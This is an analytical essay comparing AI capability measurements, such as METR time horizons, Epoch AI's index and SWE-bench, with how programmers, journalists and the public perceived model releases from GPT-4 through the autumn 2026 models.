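A benchmark can also miss a gain if it tests the wrong kind of task. SWE-bench consists of separate bug fixes, and an agent that can work for hours might show its advantage only on longer tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, should capture that advantage. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives both the original estimates and new ones from a larger set of tasks. All figures are in minutes, with the uncertainty range in brackets.

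| Model | Released | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 make the clearest comparison, because all three measures cover both. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the SWE-bench score rose by 2 points and Epoch's index did not change, but the time horizon doubled on the first estimate and grew by half on the revised one. So the objection is partly right, because performance on long tasks improved while the usual scores barely changed.

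Opus 4.5's time horizon was close to the existing trend, however, rather than a jump above it. Since the start of 2024, the time horizon had been doubling every 109 days on METR's original tasks. Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, so the trend predicted a doubling from GPT-5, to 276 minutes, and METR measured 289. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the trend predicted growth by a factor of 3.3, and the actual factor was 3.4. On the revised figures, the trend is steeper and Opus 4.5 falls below it. METR had likewise called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best model it had measured before Opus 4.5, an on-trend improvement.

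The trend itself was fast. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Someone who had last seriously tried an agent in the spring would have found a much better one at Christmas, even though no single release had departed from the trend.

These estimates are uncertain. The first range for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to about 21, because METR had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. The revised set has 31, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the rest would take. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 Achieves 50%-Time Horizon of Around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The model presumably isn't better at longer tasks,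 so the choice of tasks must be affecting the result. The data show no sign of a jump, but the ranges are too wide to rule one out.

Another of METR's figures casts doubt on the programmers' account. The length of task that Opus 4.5 completed 80 per cent of the time was only 27 minutes, slightly less than the 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If models had crossed a threshold of reliability in December, this figure should have risen. The explanation may be that programmers often don't need 80 per cent reliability. When a project has good automatic tests, failed attempts are easy to spot and discard, so a model can be useful even if it succeeds only about half the time or less, and at those rates Opus 4.5's longer horizon does matter.

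### Model or tool?

Claude Code, rather than Opus 4.5 itself, might have made the difference, much as the chat page did for GPT-3.5. METR tested this in *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by running Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples, almost an even split. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in only 14.5 per cent of samples. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with barely changed its result.

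Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence to the contrary, that specialist scaffolds can outperform a general one. But they compared a small sample with only one baseline, and they say a different baseline could have changed the result.

METR's test also doesn't reflect how people use these tools. Its tasks run without a user, though GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more for one. Programmers using these tools check the work, correct bad plans and ask for changes. The test can therefore show that Claude Code didn't make Opus 4.5 more capable, but it can't show that Claude Code made no difference to users.

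METR had already tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, so programmers had the tool for months before they reported a phase shift. What changed in the autumn was the model inside it and the price. In 2022, by contrast, a new interface to an existing model set off the reaction to ChatGPT.

### Hidden gains and inflated impressions

If people notice an improvement that a benchmark doesn't measure, it should show up later when the same model is tested on better or broader benchmarks. R1 still ranks below o1 now that the index includes many more benchmarks, so people who believed DeepSeek had caught up with or passed the American companies overestimated the model. People who had only used free chatbots had good reason to be pleased, because R1 was much better than what they had used before.

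GPT-4o had become better at generating images, but the usual benchmarks weren't designed to measure that skill, so the lack of a benchmark gain doesn't show whether people overreacted. Blind votes between image generators would be the proper way to test this.

Time-horizon measurements support programmers' impressions of the direction and rough size of the change in coding agents over 2025, which SWE-bench Verified understated. But they don't support the impression that ability jumped in December. People would also have perceived a jump then if steadily improving agents had become good enough for many programmers at about that time, or if a few well-known programmers had publicly changed their minds over the holiday. Telling these explanations apart from each other and from a real jump would require weekly records, starting before Opus 4.5 came out, of how much work programmers gave to agents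 and how much of the resulting work they kept.

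## Benchmark gains that most people did not notice

Some large benchmark gains drew little public reaction or were misread. The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's models had improved about as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and possibly much more, but many commentators took the release as a sign that AI progress was stalling.

### GPT-4 behind a subscription

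GPT-4, released in March 2023, only partly fits this pattern, because people in the field certainly noticed the improvement. It scores 8 to 13 points above the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on Epoch AI's index. Obsolete suggests that it was perhaps a bigger event for insiders than ChatGPT. Duolingo, Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and others built it into their products, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, soon began warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Obsolete also reports that ChatGPT users who got the upgrade were astonished.

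Most users didn't get GPT-4 at first, because OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT only by subscription. Everyone else used the same page as before and still got answers from GPT-3.5. It is unknown whether overall use rose in response, because OpenAI's weekly counts start too late and outside estimates disagree. Some people may also have used GPT-4 in another company's product without knowing it.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 in steps

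OpenAI did not release another model with a new whole version number for 29 months, but it released many other models in between. The table lists the main steps, with capability estimates from the version of Ho and colleagues' analysis that extends back before 2023. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores on the public version of the index. Text-davinci-001, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, stands in for GPT-3.

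| Model | Released | Capability | Step | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 2021 | 1.01 | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.62 | +0.61 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (latest 2024 version) | November 2024 | 1.76 | +0.14 | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.26 | +0.50 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.48 | +0.22 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.61 | +0.13 | 150.0 |

The four steps after GPT-4 add up to 0.99 units, compared with 0.61 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The step to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, accounts for half of the 0.99, and the step to GPT-5 for only about an eighth. The total gain from GPT-4 to o1 was 0.64, slightly more than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

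Even o1's gain came in two steps. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024. It scored 135.8 on the public index, about 7 points above the GPT-4o of the time, and the full o1 scored another 7 points higher in December.

Specialists recognized how much o1 improved on earlier models. In August 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI called it a dramatic improvement and argued that OpenAI should probably have named it GPT-5. The wider public had less chance to notice, because OpenAI sold o1 to subscribers, who had to pick it from a menu of confusingly named models. The best sign that most people missed it is that DeepSeek-R1, a slightly weaker model of the same kind, caused a sensation as a free app a month after o1's release.

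OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it to users until April 2025. According to Obsolete, the announcement impressed people who follow AI much as GPT-4 had, though on a smaller scale, because o3 beat the previous best scores by more than ten percentage points on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. By the time o3 was released, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 2.4 points behind it on the index.

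### The reception of GPT-5

New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing. The New Yorker asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", but Nathan Lambert, the researcher who had questioned DeepSeek's costs, called it "phenomenal". The Understanding AI article described GPT-5 as the most capable model its writer had ever used, though not the breakthrough the name had led people to expect.

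The disappointment spread to Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete connects this disappointment with Trump's decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The connection is plausible but weakly supported, because it relies mostly on the order of events.

The New Scientist article also claimed that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Obsolete asked Alex Wilkins, who wrote the article, for examples, and he gave two. On MMLU, a test of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, GPT-4 scored 67 per cent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 per cent.

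Those figures are correct, but they don't support the conclusion. GPT-4's score on MMLU left only 14 points to gain, so no later model could have repeated its 42-point jump. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third of the problems and GPT-5 failed about one in fifteen, or about a fifth as many.

Harder tests left more room. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 per cent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent and GPT-5 Pro nearly 97. (Neither pair is a clean comparison. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are both newer than the original GPT-4, and GPT-5 Pro was better than the model most people were using.)

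Epoch AI compared the two jumps using benchmarks that people in AI were citing in each period and on which the older model had scored poorly. It found dramatic gains both times, which is good evidence against the view that GPT-5 barely improved on GPT-4. The comparison can't establish which jump was larger, though, because a low score for the older model leaves the newer one a lot of room to improve.

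### Which jump was larger?

Comparing the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 requires a scale with no maximum score. On Ho and colleagues' index, the second jump was about 1.6 times as large as the first. On METR's time horizon, the first jump was larger. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

Ho and colleagues provide a way to see where the two measures part. They found that capability, C, predicts a model's time horizon fairly well through the formula

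time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so a gain of 0.61 units should multiply the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.61), or about 9.5.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Growth in time horizon implied by that gain | 9.5-fold | 39-fold |
| Growth in time horizon as measured | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |

For the second jump, the implied and measured figures are reasonably close, given how uncertain time horizons are. With METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, the measured growth would be about 40-fold if GPT-4's figure stayed the same. The implied and measured figures differ mainly for the first jump, and the size of that difference depends on how weak GPT-3 was.

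The index probably makes GPT-3 look too strong, because text-davinci-001 had been instruction-tuned and scored higher on most benchmarks than the original 2020 GPT-3. Ho and colleagues also warn that sparse data make their estimates for such early models especially unreliable. They fitted the formula above to newer models, so applying it to GPT-3 means extrapolating. METR's figure of nine seconds for GPT-3 is also rough.

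The index therefore doesn't establish Ho and colleagues' claim that the second jump was nearly twice the first, but both measures support the view that it was at least similar in size. The second jump also took less time. Even on Epoch's less favourable figures, the time horizon doubled every 6.6 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.2 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Why it felt smaller

Ho and colleagues suggest that, besides poor data, one explanation is that there were many more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. People compare a new model with the best one they already have. For a subscriber who had been using o3, GPT-5 was a gain of 3 points on the public index, not 24. The new features had also arrived one by one. At launch, GPT-4 could read text and images and reply in text. By August 2025, ChatGPT could also search the web, run code, make pictures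 and hold a spoken conversation. Obsolete invites readers to imagine the reaction if all of that had appeared on one day.

That explanation fits journalists, researchers and subscribers, but not the much larger number of people who used ChatGPT for free and had mostly been getting GPT-4o. OpenAI shut down the older models when it launched GPT-5 in August, so these users went from a model that scores 129 to one that scores 150. DeepSeek-R1 had given free users a gain half that size in January, yet it caused a bigger stir worldwide, so the size of the gain alone did not determine the reaction.

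Part of the answer may be that free users did not get the model that scored 150. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models behind one page, and OpenAI did not make clear which one was answering. Ho and colleagues' score for GPT-5 comes from its highest reasoning setting, but many everyday questions would have gone to a quicker model. The gap between such models can be large. In Epoch AI's table, the later GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, but GPT-5.5 Instant, released twelve days after it for quick replies, scores 143.6, about the same as o1, which was then nearly a year and a half old.

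Whether people notice a gain also depends on what they ask for. In the index's formula, a model's success depends on its capability minus the task's difficulty, so we can calculate how each jump would look on easier and harder tasks. The capabilities below are Ho and colleagues' estimates, but the difficulties (0, 1.3 and 2.5, all with a slope of 3) are invented.

| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | First gain (points) | Second gain (points) |
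|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.2% | 99.96% | 4 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 30% | 72% | 98% | 43 | 26 |
| Hard | 1% | 7% | 58% | 6 | 52 |

Someone whose requests are mostly of medium difficulty would find the jump to GPT-4 much more impressive than the jump to GPT-5, even though it is the smaller gain in capability. Someone who sends 20 easy requests a week would see GPT-4 fail about once every six or seven weeks, so they would take months to notice that a newer model almost never fails. Only people with hard tasks would find the jump to GPT-5 more impressive.

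Nobody has measured where everyday requests fall on this scale, and many of them, such as a request for a kind letter, have no clear pass mark. But most ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, information or writing, which GPT-4 already handled fairly well. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model of November 2026. Its benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate and concentrates on fields like chip design and biology, where the paper expects better models to matter most. This supports the point only indirectly, because a task can fail to justify the price of the best model even if no cheaper model does it perfectly.

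The gains of 2024 and 2025 were also largest in mathematics and programming, which most people never ask about and could not judge if they did. A reader commenting on the Obsolete article put the problem more generally: "if a model were smarter than me, how could I tell?" It takes a mathematician to tell a sound proof from a flawed one, so after a certain point two models look equally clever to everyone else.

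GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a landmark, as Understanding AI points out, so people expected the same of GPT-5. In early 2025 OpenAI had a candidate for the name, a model much larger than GPT-4 and trained with far more computing power. Its performance was so disappointing that the company called it GPT-4.5, and Sam Altman introduced it as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". It scored above GPT-4o but well below o1. OpenAI then used the name GPT-5 for a reorganization of ChatGPT meant to spare users from choosing among models. Altman still raised hopes by saying the new model had scared him and comparing its use to having an adviser with a doctorate in any topic.

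Expectations like these probably explain much of the reviews' harshness. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 3.3 points higher than GPT-5, slightly more than GPT-5's gain over o3, although its name suggested only a minor update.

When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI withdrew the old models without warning, a decision it soon reversed, and technical faults disrupted the first days. These problems must have lost GPT-5 some goodwill, but they are the weakest of the explanations. The headlines were about the pace of progress, and a badly handled launch would not by itself make anyone think that AI research was reaching its limits.

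ChatGPT gained weekly users only about half as fast between July and October 2025 as it had between February and July. This is weak evidence that the public was not especially impressed by the release, because growth can slow for many reasons. Business customers may have felt differently, since Altman told journalists that their demand for OpenAI's models doubled after the release. He had an incentive to report strong demand that week, but his claim is plausible because a business would notice the gains first in coding and data work.

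### Whether the disappointed users were right

There is a reasonable argument that users were right to be unimpressed. AI companies aim at benchmarks, and the ones in the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Such an index will rise quickly when companies find a method that suits those tests, such as reinforcement learning, whether or not the models get better at anything else. On this view, a user who found GPT-5 no more helpful than GPT-4o with a difficult email to a landlord was judging a real ability that the index leaves out. The same applies to programming, where the maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written code that passed its tests.

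This is probably true for many users, since a new model adds little for someone whose tasks the old one already handled. But Marcus and the headline writers were making a broader claim about the state of the technology, and some of what they said implied a forecast.

Understanding AI made a cautious version of the forecast, noting that there had been no big jump for six months and suggesting that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns, though it said it was hard to be certain. The index also shows no big jump, but it does not show diminishing returns. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 7 points in four steps, none larger than 2.5. GPT-5 scored almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI later drew through the reasoning models, which passes through 150.1 on GPT-5's release date.

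Measured progress sped up during the period when people came to think it was slowing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the record score rose 90 per cent faster from April 2024, and that time horizons grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024. The method deserves some suspicion, because when Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. A false alarm is less likely given that both measures sped up, and neither is evidence of a slowdown.

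The gain since August 2025 is harder to dispute. The record on the index rose from 150 that month to 174 in November 2026, a gain of 24 points in 15 months. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was the same size but took 29 months. Epoch AI changed its scoring method shortly before the latest figure, but that moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The sceptics' claims about usefulness have held up better than their claims about progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it sets for its employees. A pass-or-fail test can't show how much the models had improved, because a model that narrowly misses the standard gets the same result as one that misses it by a lot. But it does show how a manager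 could see benchmark scores rise for a year and still be unable to give a model the job.

### The models of autumn 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, report that this beat the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

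Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, gives a score of about 168 for the second week of November, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead at the usual pace, and at the top of the range. A score that high would occasionally occur even if the trend had not changed. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be helping to speed up AI research, but they call the result "just one data point".

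Scores this recent also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, which was close to the trend, but by November the score was 169. That 3-point revision is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra.

A second index shows a similar rise. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and ranks behind only Fable 5.2. The index uses a different scale from Epoch AI's, so points on the two can't be added or compared.

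Ordinary users seem likely to miss these gains. When Lee scored GPT-6 Astra separately by subject, it set a record of 170 in mathematics but reached only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The companies also steer everyday users to other models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and a cheaper model, Sol, for everyday work. Sol gained 2 points on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 5 for Astra.

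Sol's 2-point gain brought it level with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model earlier that autumn, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. People who never pay for the best model thus get much the same ability a little later, when it has become cheap. Most people are less likely to notice an improvement that reaches them through a series of price cuts, because it has no single launch day. Stewart (2026) reports an estimate in *The Epoch Brief* for October that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year for three years.

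There is no good evidence yet on whether ordinary users noticed the November models. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but that polling was done before the models came out. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in both September and early December, but the number could have changed by tens of millions without affecting the rounded figure. That figure also doesn't measure use of Fable 5.2, which people use through Anthropic's products.
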